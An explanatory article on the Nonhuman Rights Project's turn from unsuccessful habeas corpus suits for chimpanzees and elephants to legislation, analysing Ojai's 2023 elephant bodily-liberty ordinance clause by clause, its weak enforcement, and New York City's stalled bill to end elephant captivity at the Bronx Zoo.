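# The Nonhuman Rights Project's turn to legislation: the Ojai elephant ordinance and other bills

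## Why did the Nonhuman Rights Project add legislation to its court cases?

The Nonhuman Rights Project (NhRP) is an American non-profit organisation that seeks legal rights for animals. The attorney Steven M. Wise founded it in 1996. Since December 2013 it has asked courts in several US states to free captive chimpanzees and elephants, and no court has yet agreed. In late 2016 it also began to prepare legislation. One result is a September 2023 ordinance in Ojai, California, that gave elephants a "right to bodily liberty".

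The Nonhuman Rights Project (NhRP) wants animals to count as legal persons. A legal person is an entity, such as a human or a corporation, that the law treats as able to hold rights or duties. Lawyers disagree about how many rights or duties this takes. American law has long treated animals as property instead. Animal welfare law limits what people may do to animals, for example by punishing cruelty, but it gives animals no rights of their own, which affects who can go to court. The NhRP points out on its website that usually only the government can enforce a cruelty statute, even when a government body is committing the cruelty. A legislature can change this by allowing private enforcement, which lets people other than public officials sue when someone breaks the law.

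### The habeas corpus cases

The NhRP began with the common law, which is law that judges make by deciding cases. According to Animal Charity Evaluators' *Conversation with Matthew Dominguez of the Nonhuman Rights Project* (2017), a summary of an interview with the NhRP's head of government relations, Wise thought the courts were the sensible place to start because judges had used the common law before to recognise the rights of people whom the law had shut out. Wise chose habeas corpus, a court procedure for testing whether someone's confinement is lawful and ordering their release if it is not.

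In a typical case, the NhRP chooses as its client an individual animal from a species for which it has good scientific evidence of self-awareness and autonomy. In 2016, its list was great apes, elephants, dolphins and whales. It petitions a state court for habeas corpus on the animal's behalf and attaches sworn statements from scientists who study the species. It uses these statements to argue that the animal is autonomous, meaning roughly that it directs its own behaviour and does not merely react. It then argues that an autonomous being has a common-law right to bodily liberty, so the confinement is illegal. Because releasing an animal such as a chimpanzee into an American town would be unsafe, the NhRP asks the court to order a move to a sanctuary.

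Two of the NhRP's first clients were Tommy, a chimpanzee in a small cage on a used-trailer lot in Gloversville, New York, and Kiko, who lived in a cage in a cement storefront in Niagara Falls. *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey* (Fahey, 2026) describes both petitions. Fahey, a retired judge of New York's highest court who now supports the NhRP's position, wrote the brief to advise the court in a later case. The NhRP argued that the detention itself was unlawful. Fahey notes that it did not allege any breach of the cruelty laws or ask for better living conditions. The NhRP chose this approach deliberately, because a victory over the state of the cage would have come under animal welfare law and left Tommy's legal status as a thing unchanged.

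The trial courts refused both petitions, ruling that a chimpanzee is not a person. In 2014 an appeals court in Albany upheld the refusal in Tommy's case and added that it would be inappropriate to give chimpanzees legal rights because they cannot bear legal duties or answer for their actions. A second appeals court ruled against Kiko, and in 2015 the state's highest court declined to hear either case.

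### The decision to add legislation

The change came in November 2016, when the Nonhuman Rights Project (2016) issued a statement introducing Matthew Dominguez as director of public affairs and government relations and Lisa Rainwater as campaigns director. It announced local campaigns for ordinances, ballot initiatives and referenda, to run "in tandem with litigation". The same statement reported a new appeal for Tommy, a fresh filing for Kiko and a first elephant case in preparation, so the organisation took up legislation without leaving the courts.

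Dominguez gave the reasons in the July 2017 interview with Animal Charity Evaluators, which assesses animal charities for donors. One reason was that some judges doubted that animal rights were a matter for courts at all. Dominguez thought they misunderstood their job. In the NhRP's view, a common-law court has the authority, and even an obligation, to extend the law to animals. But he agreed with the judges that a legislature could recognise such rights too.

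He also thought public opinion had shifted. He said that legislators had given bills to protect pigs no priority ten years earlier, but were now often keen to pass them. HBO had backed a documentary about the NhRP, *Unlocking the Cage*. A 2015 Gallup poll showed rising support for animal rights, and four members of New York's city council had called themselves animal rights activists when the city passed a bill on circuses. This evidence is rather weak, because people who tell a pollster that animals should have rights may want only kinder treatment. The farm bills he mentioned were also welfare bills, the kind he had worked on for five years at the Humane Society of the United States and had come to find too limited.

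Dominguez said the NhRP team had no preference about how animals got their rights, provided the rights were meaningful and legally enforceable. The courts had looked more promising at first, but now legislation seemed possible too. Advice from Evan Wolfson of Freedom to Marry, the campaign for same-sex marriage, encouraged the team to see a parallel with its own cause. The timing also involved some luck, because the organisation wanted someone who already knew its work, and Dominguez had taken Wise's law school class and had experience of grassroots campaigns.

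This account comes from Dominguez, whose job was to make the legislative programme succeed, and he was speaking to an evaluator whose opinion matters to donors, so his optimism should be discounted. The NhRP had not yet introduced a bill and planned to begin in 2018, on a total annual budget of $700,000 to $800,000. Dominguez nevertheless hoped that one major American city would pass rights-based legislation within two or three years, and that a court would recognise an animal's right to liberty within five. The NhRP did pursue bills in New York City, but Ojai, which is not a major city, acted only in 2023, after his deadline had passed. The five years for a court victory ended in July 2022, a month after the organisation's most important defeat.

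### Happy's case

That defeat concerned Happy, an Asian elephant at the Bronx Zoo. Her captors took her from the wild when she was about a year old, and she had lived at the zoo since 1977. The zoo put down her companion Grumpy after two other elephants attacked and severely injured her. After a later companion died in 2006, Happy lived apart from other elephants. She was the first elephant to pass the mirror test, which checks whether an animal recognises its own reflection. The NhRP petitioned for her in 2018 and accepted that the zoo complied with every rule on elephant care. The trial judge found that Happy was an intelligent, autonomous being and expressed sympathy, but dismissed the case because earlier appeal rulings required it.

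On 14 June 2022 the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, upheld the dismissal by five votes to two. In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Breheny*, Chief Judge DiFiore wrote for the majority that habeas corpus protects people's liberty because they are human, so an animal's intelligence or autonomy is irrelevant, however good the evidence for it. She repeated the argument about duties and rejected the comparison with corporations, because they bear legal duties in exchange for their rights and cannot use habeas corpus either. New York courts also generally grant the writ only to someone entitled to immediate release, and the NhRP was asking to move Happy from one confinement to another, at a sanctuary. The majority took that request as an admission that Happy had no right to be at liberty.

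The majority argued mainly from consequences. DiFiore asked whether dogs, pigs and cows would also get a hearing if autonomy were enough to earn one. The majority foresaw a flood of petitions against farmers, pet owners and laboratories, and no clear standard for deciding which species qualified or who could sue for them. It closed by saying that public discussion of how to protect animals "should be directed to the legislature".

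Yet in the same opinion the majority concedes that courts, not the legislature, ultimately define the scope of the common-law writ. By the judges' own account, no statute prevented them from extending it. They sent the NhRP to the legislature because they thought a court should not make so large a change. They also treated existing statutes as evidence against Happy. New York's cruelty law defines an animal as every living creature except a human being, and the majority read such wording as endorsing the distinction between humans and animals. If that reasoning is sound, every new welfare law makes the next habeas petition slightly harder to win. That would give the NhRP another reason, which Dominguez had not mentioned, to want statutes that confer rights outright.

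Judge Rowan Wilson, dissenting, thought the word "person" was a distraction. English and American judges had used habeas corpus to free enslaved people whom the law classed as property, and to help wives and children who had no separate legal identity, without waiting for a statute. The majority called this an odious comparison. Wilson replied that he was comparing uses of the writ, and he wrote at length about the harm done by likening Black people to animals. He answered the concern about a flood of petitions by pointing to the aftermath of the Somerset ruling of 1772, which freed one enslaved man in England. Thousands were in bondage there, but only two others gained their freedom through habeas proceedings in the following year, both by settlement.

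Wilson would have sent the case back for a hearing at which a judge weighed the value of keeping Happy confined, to her, the zoo and society, against the value of releasing her. The majority objected that habeas corpus is for deciding whether a detention is legal, not where the detainee would be better off. Wilson's test seems to me the weakest point in the dissent, because it comes close to a judgment about welfare, and the NhRP had built its case on liberty.

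Judge Jenny Rivera, in a separate dissent, would have granted the writ at once. She called the majority's reasoning circular because it gave humans the right for being human and denied it to elephants for not being human. The law also protects infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities, who cannot bear duties. She took the opposite view from DiFiore on the legislature's role. She wrote that legislators may add to an animal's protections, but that a right to liberty based on autonomy doesn't require their permission and can't be taken away by them.

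### Since 2022

The NhRP continued to lose in court. In January 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court refused habeas corpus to five elderly African elephants at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo. The court noted that other courts had denied every one of the organisation's habeas petitions for the same or very similar reasons, according to the law firm Duane Morris's blog post *Colorado Supreme Court Concludes (Unsurprisingly) That Elephants Aren’t Persons*. Christopher Berry of the NhRP told the ABA Journal that other movements had also lost early, and that each state has its own body of law. Later that year the Michigan Court of Appeals ruled against the organisation's chimpanzee clients at a roadside zoo. The NhRP has widened its litigation and now also tries to establish enforceable rights under existing cruelty statutes for other animals, including beagles in research facilities.

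Its most advanced case is in Hawaiʻi, where it petitioned in 2023 on behalf of Mari and Vaigai, two Asian elephants at the city-run Honolulu Zoo. A trial court dismissed the petition in 2024, and the state's Intermediate Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal on 28 January 2026. In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. City and County of Honolulu*, Presiding Judge Hiraoka (2026) held that a Hawaiʻi statute has entirely replaced the common-law writ of habeas corpus. The statute makes habeas corpus available to "persons", and he held that the plain meaning of that word excludes elephants. This is an important difference from New York, where both the majority and the dissenters had agreed that the legislature could not narrow the writ.

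The other two judges on the panel wrote separately and were sympathetic to the elephants, but they did not think they were free to ignore the legislature's directive. They told the NhRP that it could petition the legislature for the change it wanted, a suggestion the organisation had already called an abdication of judicial duty. The NhRP will use legislatures, but it has never accepted that courts may pass the question to them, a position Dominguez took in 2017. Davis, its lead lawyer in the case, argued in *Our Case for Elephant Rights in Hawai‘i Continues* that the ruling would halt the development of the state's common law just as science was providing it with new facts.

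The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court agreed in June 2026 to review the decision, and heard argument on 9 November in a school theatre in front of some 500 students. *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Is Worthy Of Freedom From Captivity* (Angarone, 2026) reported that Davis asked the justices only to declare Mari and Vaigai eligible for a hearing on whether they can go free. The city's lawyer, Patricia Sendao, called the request a "sweeping pronouncement" that would alter the state's animal welfare laws, according to blooloop's *Honolulu Zoo elephants seek legal right to "liberty" in Hawaii Supreme Court* (2026). DiFiore had used the same phrase in Happy's case, quoting a Connecticut court that had earlier rejected the NhRP's arguments.

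The justices had not ruled by early December 2026. According to Civil Beat's *should animals have human rights* (2026), a decision for the NhRP would probably apply only to these two elephants, though Davis hopes it would persuade judges elsewhere. If the court instead agrees with Hiraoka that the statute has displaced the common law, the NhRP will need the state legislature to change the law before it can win habeas corpus for an elephant in Hawaiʻi.

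## What does the Ojai ordinance say, and what can it do?

While judges were turning down its petitions, the NhRP found a council willing to legislate in Ojai, a California mountain town of about 7,900 people, according to E&E News. The council adopted the ordinance five weeks after the subject of elephants first came up there.

### How the council passed it

Councilmember Leslie Rule raised the idea at a meeting on 22 August 2023. The council held a first reading on 12 September and adopted the ordinance on 26 September by four votes to one. The signed text, the City of Ojai's *Ordinance No. 940* (2023), lists Francina, Lang, Stix and Rule in favour and Whitman against.

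Andrew Whitman objected mainly to passing a law about elephants. According to Foster (2023), in *Ojai Becomes First US City to Recognize Bodily Rights of an Animal*, he thought they were a suitable subject for a resolution, which states a council's opinion. He also thought the council should finish other work first and, if it wanted to help animals, start with local wildlife. Rule and Suza Francina answered that the city was still working on wildlife, and Rule called the ordinance "a start, not an end".

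In early 2024 the council passed another animal measure, this time unanimously. It banned the sale and use of glue traps, which catch rodents and sometimes larger animals. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ojai becomes 2nd U.S. city to ban ‘horrible, indiscriminate killing devices’* (2024), a city analyst cited the elephant ordinance as part of Ojai's long history of promoting animal welfare. The NhRP, however, had backed the ordinance because it went beyond welfare.

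It is unclear which clauses of the ordinance the NhRP wrote. The Nonhuman Rights Project's press release *California City Passes Historic Animal Rights Legislation* (2023) presents the ordinance as a joint product with the city. The Washington Times (2023) reported that the NhRP had helped to write it, and Common Dreams that the group had also lobbied for it. But the city did legal work too. Two of its managers, Alameda and Scott (2023), told the council in *Second Reading and Adoption of Ordinance Adding the Right to Bodily Liberty* that the annual legal budget covered the cost of drafting. They mentioned the NhRP only as a source on elephants' memory, learning, empathy and self-awareness. The NhRP probably supplied the idea and some of the language, which the city's lawyers then fitted into the municipal code.

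The local inspiration for the ordinance was Tarra, an elephant who lived in captivity in the Ojai Valley in the early 1980s and performed on roller skates. In 1995 she became the first resident of what is now the largest elephant sanctuary in the United States. By 2023 Ojai had no elephants and no zoo, and the nearest zoos, in Santa Barbara and Moorpark, had no elephants either. The NhRP counted 19 captive elephants in California that September, and the ordinance changed nothing for them.

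### The text, clause by clause

The ordinance took effect on 26 October 2023 as a new article in the animal chapter of Ojai's municipal code. The published code (City of Ojai, 2023) has the same operative wording as the draft the council voted on.

In the preamble, which does not appear in the code, the council "recognizes" a fundamental right of elephants and says it will "codify" it. These verbs imply that elephants already had the right and the council was only writing it down. The NhRP speaks of the common-law right in the same way.

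The ordinance defines "bodily liberty" as "freedom from forced confinement, extraneous control, or restricted choice imposed by any person". It adds that this liberty entails being able to act autonomously, without restraint or coercion. The definition is so broad that, read literally, it rules out a locked gate or a lead rope, however kind the keeper. An official applying it would not need to ask, as under a welfare law, whether the enclosure was large enough or the food adequate. The definition also covers only what people impose on an elephant, so it creates no duty to feed or shelter one.

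"Designated species" means every animal in the family Elephantidae, including Asian and African elephants. In Happy's case, DiFiore had worried that a right based on autonomy would give courts no clear place to stop extending it. The council avoided this problem by naming one family of animals. That choice is somewhat inconsistent, because the council's reasons for protecting elephants, such as self-awareness and learning, also apply to chimpanzees.

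The ordinance defines "person" to include human beings, corporations, partnerships, trusts, public bodies and other organisations. All of these must respect the right, including public bodies such as a city-run zoo. Elephants are not listed. The word "includes" means the definition does not strictly exclude them, but treating them as persons would give absurd results, because an elephant that blocked another elephant's path would be breaking the law.

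Whether the ordinance makes an elephant a legal person therefore depends on how one defines the term. The NhRP holds that any being with the capacity for even one legal right is a person, and on that view an elephant in Ojai qualifies. Lawyers who require more than one right, or the ability to bear duties, can conclude that elephants are still property with unusually strong protection, and the ordinance does not forbid owning them.

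The central provision gives each elephant within the city the right to bodily liberty and forbids any person to prevent an elephant from exercising it. This prohibition imposes a duty on everyone else, which departs from the theory that the NhRP had put to the New York courts. In its appeal brief for Happy, the Nonhuman Rights Project (2020) relied on the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between claim rights and immunity rights. A claim right, such as a right under a contract, corresponds to a duty that somebody else owes. An immunity right corresponds to a disability, meaning that others lack the legal power to interfere with the holder's position. The NhRP accepted that the ability to bear duties matters for claim rights, but it classed bodily liberty as an immunity, so that an elephant's inability to bear duties would be irrelevant.

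The right in the Ojai ordinance looks more like a claim, because it imposes a duty on other people. That might have caused the NhRP difficulty in court, but a council can confer such a right without settling the theory behind it. In their report to the council, Alameda and Scott do not discuss whether elephants can bear duties, which was the point on which Tommy the chimpanzee had lost in Albany.

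The ordinance makes two exceptions. A person may confine an elephant at a sanctuary accredited by the Global Federation of Animal Sanctuaries, or at an unaccredited sanctuary that lets the elephant exercise its autonomy, keeps it off public display, does not try to breed it and houses it in a setting that closely resembles its natural habitat. The ordinance does not define "sanctuary", but it describes an elephant in one as "being held captive", which is close to how the New York majority had seen Happy's proposed move.

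Together, these clauses make the ordinance a captivity ban, a law that forbids keeping a species except under stated conditions. Ojai's general article on wild animals, published on eCode360, lets a person keep a wild animal after adequately providing for its confinement and control, and bring one into the city with a permit. The ordinance replaces that article for elephants. Read literally, it also means that a sanctuary no longer needs a permit to bring in an elephant, and that the city loses its power to destroy a dangerous elephant on the loose. The council may not have intended either result.

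The ordinance treats elephants as holders of rights, but a passage near the end also treats them as resources. California requires environmental review of many government decisions, and the council justified skipping it by finding that the ordinance preserves elephants, "who are each individually natural resources".

### Enforcement, and a circus elephant

Police officers, code enforcement officers and anyone else the city manager designates are to enforce the ordinance. A violation is an infraction, the lowest grade of offence. The city attorney may also ask a court for an injunction (an order to do or stop doing something) or other relief.

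If a circus brought an elephant to Ojai for a weekend and kept her in a pen between shows, a city officer could cite the circus on the first day. Under the City of Ojai's general penalty rules, each day is a separate offence, with a maximum fine of $50 for the first, $100 for the second within a year and $250 for each one after that. The circus could be fined at most $150 for the two days.

The city might try to charge a violator with a misdemeanour, since its general rules treat an intentional violation as one, with a fine of up to $500, up to six months in jail, or both. But the elephant ordinance states that a violator "shall be guilty of an infraction", and a defence lawyer would argue that this specific wording prevails over the general rules. The city can also treat the confinement as a public nuisance and end it. Its procedure for recovering enforcement costs is little use against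 a visitor who stays for two days, because it begins with a written notice and a deadline for compliance, and the recipient then has ten days to ask for a hearing.

An injunction would be the strongest remedy if the city attorney could get one in time. It might order the circus to stop confining the elephant in Ojai, but the circus could comply by driving her out of town, because the right exists only within the city. No clause provides for sending an elephant to a sanctuary or taking her from her owner. A judge with general powers to devise a remedy might go further, but the ordinance contains no instruction to do so.

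The ordinance has no private enforcement provision, so neither residents nor the NhRP can sue under it. A spectator who saw the elephant in her pen could report it to the city but do little else. Officers "shall" enforce the ordinance, but it gives nobody a way to compel them if they don't. The NhRP criticizes cruelty statutes for the same limitation.

The circus would also be breaking state law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 313* (2019) bars circuses from using any animals other than domestic dogs, cats and horses. The Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Circus Cruelty Prevention Act* (2019) gives the law's effective date as 2020, more than three years before Ojai acted. The state act has no language about rights, but a circus owner has far more reason to fear it than the ordinance, because the civil penalty runs up to $25,000 a day and the same weekend could cost $50,000.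 As with the ordinance, only public officials can bring a case, including the state's attorney general and district attorneys.

The ordinance adds most in cases the state act does not cover. The state act applies to performances and exempts rodeos. The ordinance makes the confinement itself an offence, so it would also apply to a rodeo elephant, a private owner's elephant, or a circus elephant waiting in a trailer in Ojai for a show in another state.

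### Could the elephant use habeas corpus?

The ordinance never mentions habeas corpus, and it names no guardian or other human who could act for an elephant. Its text therefore does not support E&E News's report that an elephant in Ojai can obtain relief through a habeas corpus petition. Nor does it support what Rule seemed to have in mind during the council's debate, when she said that a being with rights "can go to court" if someone is not upholding them.

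A city council also could not have decided who may use the writ of habeas corpus, because that is a matter of state law. When Ojai voted, the NhRP had a petition before California's highest court for Amahle, Nolwazi and Mabu, three elephants at the Fresno Chaffee Zoo. The court later dismissed it without a hearing on the merits, according to an NhRP statement. In an earlier filing in the same case, the NhRP also had to argue against the idea that California's writ covers only those in state custody. It replied that this rule applies only to criminal cases. A court that disagreed would reject a petition for the circus elephant for that reason alone, because a private business holds her.

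The press claim still has some merit. An elephant in Ojai would have a right to liberty under an enacted law, which the NhRP's earlier clients did not have. Her lawyers could argue that her confinement is illegal under the ordinance and skip much of the argument about how the common law should develop. They would still need to persuade a judge that an elephant can use the writ, and the NhRP has so far lost on that question every time.

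Josh Jowitt, who lectures on animal rights at Newcastle Law School in England, told Common Dreams that American courts could no longer claim there was no precedent for an elephant's right to bodily liberty. This is only loosely true, because a city's legislation does not bind a judge as a higher court's decision does, and judges elsewhere can treat it as one town's policy. In *The first elephant rights legislation in the US*, a fundraising email for the NhRP, Rule (2024) wrote that courts had referred to the ordinance in their decisions, but she did not name the decisions or say whether the judges found it persuasive. The Colorado ruling, sixteen months after the Ojai vote, still went 6–0 against the NhRP, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Elephants Aren’t People and Can’t Sue to Leave a Zoo*.

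### Was it the first animal right in American law?

The NhRP announced that Ojai was the first American city to recognise a legal right of a nonhuman animal. It would be hard for the group to claim that Ojai was the first place in the country to do so, because it told a New York court in its 2020 brief for Happy that some animals in the state had held a legal right since 1996.

The right came from New York's pet-trust statute. In a trust, one party holds money or property for the benefit of another. Before 1996 a New Yorker could not set up a valid trust for an animal, partly because a trust needed a beneficiary who could enforce it. The statute allowed "domestic or pet animals" to be beneficiaries. In 2010 the legislature removed the word "Honorary" from the statute's title, after a New York City bar committee pointed out that "honorary" meant unenforceable and that these trusts could already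 be enforced. The NhRP reasoned that only persons can be beneficiaries of a trust, so the legislature must have recognised these animals as persons. The NhRP had set up such a trust for Happy.

If that argument is right, US law recognised a legal right for an animal at least 27 years before Ojai did. One could object that a pet trust only gives the trustee a duty to care for the animal, and gives the animal no right. Many lawyers would prefer that reading, but the NhRP can't consistently adopt it, having argued the opposite. Courtney Fern, its director of government relations, nevertheless wrote in 2025 that Ojai had recognised a legal right for an animal "for the first time in the United States".

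Ojai was also not the first city to use the language of rights. San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted eleven to none in 2014 to pass *Free and Safe Passage of Whales and Dolphins*, a resolution stating that every whale and dolphin has "the right to be free of captivity". The resolution has no definitions, prohibition or penalty, and Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's *San Francisco (USA) City Resolution* classes it as a declaration. Malibu made a similar proclamation that year, which the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor also lists. If Whitman had persuaded his colleagues to pass a resolution instead of an ordinance, Ojai would have done roughly what these two cities did nine years earlier.

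Fern was more careful when she addressed the council before the vote. In the Nonhuman Rights Project's *NhRP remarks before milestone animal rights vote*, she called the ordinance the first in the country to establish "a defined, enforceable right" for an animal. Pet trusts make even that claim debatable. It is safer to say that Ojai appears to have been the first American city to give an animal a right to liberty and attach a penalty for violating it. City Attorney Matthew Summers made a similar claim in the NhRP's press release, referring only to elephants and bodily liberty.

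### Is it only symbolic?

*Ojai, CA Becomes First U.S. City To Recognize Legal Rights Of Elephants* (Symon, 2023) reported that some critics called the ordinance a publicity stunt. Justin Barker, a political analyst who follows wildlife law, told Symon that the law covered one small city and would not be secure until somebody challenged it. He thought it invited someone to bring an elephant to Ojai to do so, and that the council should first have dealt with violations of people's liberty. Even Mark Scott, the interim city manager, who welcomed the ordinance, described it as a way to "make this statement" about elephants.

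The NhRP's first reply is that the ordinance prevents future captivity. Fern told the council that no elephant would again lose her liberty in Ojai as Tarra had. This is a fair point, since a ban can succeed by deterring people from trying. But the benefit depends on how likely an elephant was to arrive, and that was unlikely in a town with no zoo, in a state that had already banned elephants from circuses. Fern's claim is also too strong, because the fines are small and an owner willing to pay them could keep an elephant in Ojai until the city went to court.

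The other reply is that Ojai sets an example. The case for the ordinance depends mostly on this, because setting an example is the only way it could help an elephant that is now in a zoo. In *How Ojai made animal rights history*, written on the second anniversary of the vote, Fern said the NhRP had used the example in every conversation with lawmakers. She said officials and legislative staff from across the country had been in touch, and that many of them had never before seriously considered enforceable rights for animals. A working law plausibly makes such conversations easier. But Fern did not identify any of these officials or name another city or state that had passed a similar law.

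## What happened to the NhRP's other bills?

On its list of legislation, the Nonhuman Rights Project marks only Ojai's ordinance as passed. The listed measure that would most affect living elephants is a New York City bill to close the Bronx Zoo's elephant exhibit. The city council has received three versions of the bill and passed none.

### The New York City bill

In the months before New York's highest court ruled in Happy's case in June 2022, the NhRP started work on the bill with Shahana Hanif, a city councilmember from Brooklyn. According to Fern, in *New bill to ban elephant captivity in NYC*, they wanted a law ready that would send Happy and Patty, the zoo's other elephant, to a sanctuary if the judges did not. Another group, Voters for Animal Rights, helped develop the bill.

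Hanif introduced the bill as Int. 963 on 16 March 2023, six months before the Ojai vote. The New York City Council's *NYC Council Introduction 963* (2023) records eleven sponsors, on a council of 51, and shows that the bill lapsed when the session ended. Hanif reintroduced it in 2024 as Int. 213, and again on 12 February 2026 as Int. 590, the current version (New York City Council, *NYC Council Introduction 590*, 2026). It was still in the Committee on Health in June 2026. It has more time than the earlier versions had, because the present session runs until 2029.

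The New York City Council's *Int. No. 213* forbids anyone to keep, restrain or possess an elephant in the city without meeting nine conditions. The habitat must provide at least 15 usable acres per elephant, with varied terrain and room to forage. Females must live in groups, and males in a herd or close enough to other elephants to smell, see and hear them. The keeper may not breed the elephants, ride them, make them work or use them in "educational or commercial exhibitions".

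Happy and Patty reportedly had about an acre each (Custodio, 2023, *Set Bronx Zoo Elephants Happy and Patty Free, Council Bill Orders*). The NhRP argued that the zoo could keep them if it complied with the bill (Bronx Times, *City Council bill to ban elephant captivity in NYC*). This was not a realistic option, because even if the zoo had found another 28 acres, it could not have shown the elephants to visitors.

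Under New York's Int. 213, an owner who cannot comply must move the elephant to a facility that does, or to a sanctuary that meets the same four conditions that Ojai sets for unaccredited sanctuaries. The bill's text has drafting dates from March 2023 and from 2024, so its wording is probably older than Ojai's. Since the NhRP worked on both measures, it very likely copied the clause from one to the other.

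A violation would cost $1,000 a day, four times Ojai's highest daily fine. Unlike Ojai's ordinance, the bill also allows private enforcement. Any person could ask a court for an injunction and, if they won, recover reasonable legal fees, so the NhRP could have sued the zoo itself. But a private plaintiff's right to sue is suspended while the city is pursuing a penalty, so a reluctant city could delay a lawsuit by opening its own case and letting it drag on.

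That right to sue is the only right in the New York bill. The plaintiff sues on their own behalf, and the elephant has no legal standing. Since no clause names a right for the elephant, the bill is best described as a captivity ban. One could argue that a law imposing duties for an elephant's benefit gives her a right by implication, and in January 2026 the NhRP began to argue something similar about a cruelty statute.

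| | Ojai ordinance | New York City bill |
|---|---|---|
| Rights language | Gives elephants a "right to bodily liberty" | None for elephants |
| Elephants affected | None in the city | Two in 2023; one since May 2026 |
| Who enforces it | City officers and the city attorney | The city, or any person through a lawsuit |
| Opposition | One councilmember, who preferred a resolution | The zoo's operator, the Bronx borough president and several Bronx councilmembers |
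| Outcome | Adopted 4–1 in September 2023 | Introduced three times; not passed |

An elephant would gain more from the New York bill, because someone could go to court for a remedy that includes a suitable place to live. Supporting it was still a compromise for an organisation that had set out to win rights. Fern told the Bronx Times that the aims were to get both elephants released and to set a precedent that elephants should not be in captivity. Neither aim requires the council to accept that an elephant can hold a right.

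### Opposition in the Bronx

The Wildlife Conservation Society, which runs the zoo, attacked the bill the day after Hanif introduced it. Audacy's *Bronx Zoo slams 'anti-zoo agenda' after bill to ban elephant captivity* reports that the society accused the NhRP of years of "nuisance lawsuits" and of looking for another tactic after losing in every court. This complaint is a little unfair, since the judges in Happy's case had said that the issue belonged with legislators. The society's better argument was that the bill ignored Happy and Patty as individuals whose keepers knew their personalities and needs.

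Local politicians took the zoo's side. Councilmember Rafael Salamanca said that people struggling to pay for housing were being asked to support solutions to "problems that don't exist", according to the Bronx Times' *Bronx pols slam elephant captivity bill, citing impact to Bronx Zoo*. His colleague Eric Dinowitz praised the society's conservation work and mentioned that the zoo was nursing an emaciated alligator found in a Brooklyn lake back to health. The zoo draws about two million visitors a year, so councilmembers from the borough had little to gain by opposing it.

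Hanif replied that she loved the zoo and admired its conservation work, but that elephants are meant to roam in herds, not live on display or in isolation. She presented the bill as a continuation of the city's 2017 ban on wild animals in circuses. Her office told Custodio that it hoped to sign up Bronx members soon, but none of the nine sponsors named on the 2024 text represents the Bronx. Whitman had made a similar complaint about priorities in Ojai, but he had no zoo to defend there, and no other councilmember voted with him.

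Hanif's most prominent support came from the New York City Bar Association. In February 2025 it wrote to councilmembers and agency heads, urging them to get both elephants to an accredited sanctuary. In *NYC Bar Association calls for Happy and Patty’s immediate release*, Fern (2025) told the NhRP's supporters that the association had also officially endorsed the bill, and hoped the letter would attract more sponsors.

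The letter mainly asked officials to use their existing powers. The health department answered that zoos were outside its jurisdiction, and other agencies referred the question to City Hall, according to the Bronx Times' *NYC Bar Association urges city to relocate Bronx Zoo’s last two elephants*. The Wildlife Conservation Society called the association's claims "unfounded" and pointed out that federal inspectors had found no violations the previous August. The agencies' replies are a good argument for private enforcement, since the agencies might not have been willing to enforce a captivity ban themselves. City Hall promised to review the letter, but the bill stayed in committee.

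### Happy's death and Patty's future

The zoo euthanised Happy at age 55 on 26 May 2026, more than three years after Hanif first introduced the bill. According to the Wildlife Conservation Society's *At 55 years old, Happy was euthanized following hospice care* (2026), her age-related illnesses had worsened despite treatment, and an examination after her death found arthritis and several large, inoperable uterine tumours.

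Patty, who is 57, is now the only elephant in New York City. Defector's *The Other Elephant* (2026) points out that she has never been the subject of a personhood lawsuit. In 2005 she took the same mirror test as Happy and did not pass, although she showed other self-directed behaviour, such as eating in front of the mirror. A habeas petition concerns a particular animal, and the NhRP chose Happy, whose test result helped it argue for her self-awareness. One practical advantage of legislation is that the bill would cover Patty without anybody having to prove anything about her mind.

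The Bronx Zoo had already decided in 2006 to acquire no more elephants. It says Patty will be its last, but it has not decided where she will live. In June, the zoo's interim director, Craig Piper, and three members of the elephant care team visited The Elephant Sanctuary in Tennessee, according to *Bronx Zoo considers moving its last elephant to sanctuary* (Wuthmann, 2026). Twelve elephants live there on 3,000 acres. The Association of Zoos and Aquariums, which accredits the zoo, strongly recommends against keeping a female elephant alone, but it can grant an exception.

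Moving Patty carries real risks. She is about 12 years past the median life expectancy for elephants in North American zoos, and some older elephants have died after being transported. She would lose keepers who have known her for almost 30 years. She also might not get on with the other elephants, as she was one of the two elephants that attacked Happy's companion Grumpy in 2002. In the Wildlife Conservation Society's *The Future of Patty, an Asian Elephant at WCS's Bronx Zoo* (2026), Piper adds that some old elephants in sanctuaries live alone anyway because of their health or behaviour.

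On this point, the society's 2023 objection to the bill is stronger now than it was then. The bill has no exception for an elephant too old or frail to travel. It would take effect 90 days after becoming law, but the zoo says preparing Patty for a move would probably take at least 12 months. Even if the zoo began training her on the day the bill passed, it could owe about $275,000 before she left. An amendment allowing more time, or a veterinary exemption, would solve most of these problems.

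Piper also warned that the zoo could lose its accreditation if an outside body, including a legislature or a court, made the decision about Patty. The association's standards leave such decisions to zoo and veterinary professionals. The Tennessee sanctuary has the same accreditation, so the objection is to an outside body making the decision, not to sending Patty there. The same objection would apply to almost any captivity ban that covered an accredited zoo.

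The society had not announced a decision when it issued that statement on 7 July 2026. In mid-September the advocacy group Species Unite complained in *Help Us Reach 100,000 Signatures for Patty* that there had been no progress. If Patty moves or dies before the council acts, the New York bill, like Ojai's ordinance, would prevent future captivity in a city that has no elephants.

### Hawaii, Connecticut, Congress and Los Angeles

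The Nonhuman Rights Project describes its legislation as municipal ordinances that recognise the right to liberty of every member of a species within a jurisdiction. Of the six entries on its list of legislation, only the Ojai ordinance fits that description. The list does not include sponsors or distinguish bills the NhRP helped to write from those it only supported.

Two of the entries are state bills. Judging by its title, "Captive Aquatic Mammals; Display; Exhibition; Prohibition", Hawaii's belongs with the captivity bans, or at least with bans on exhibiting captive animals. Connecticut's, "An act concerning the use of certain animals in traveling animal acts", belongs with welfare measures like the circus law California passed in 2019. The NhRP does not mark either bill as passed.

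The federal bill, the Strengthening Welfare in Marine Settings (SWIMS) Act of 2024, lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025. A later Congress can take up the idea only through a new bill.

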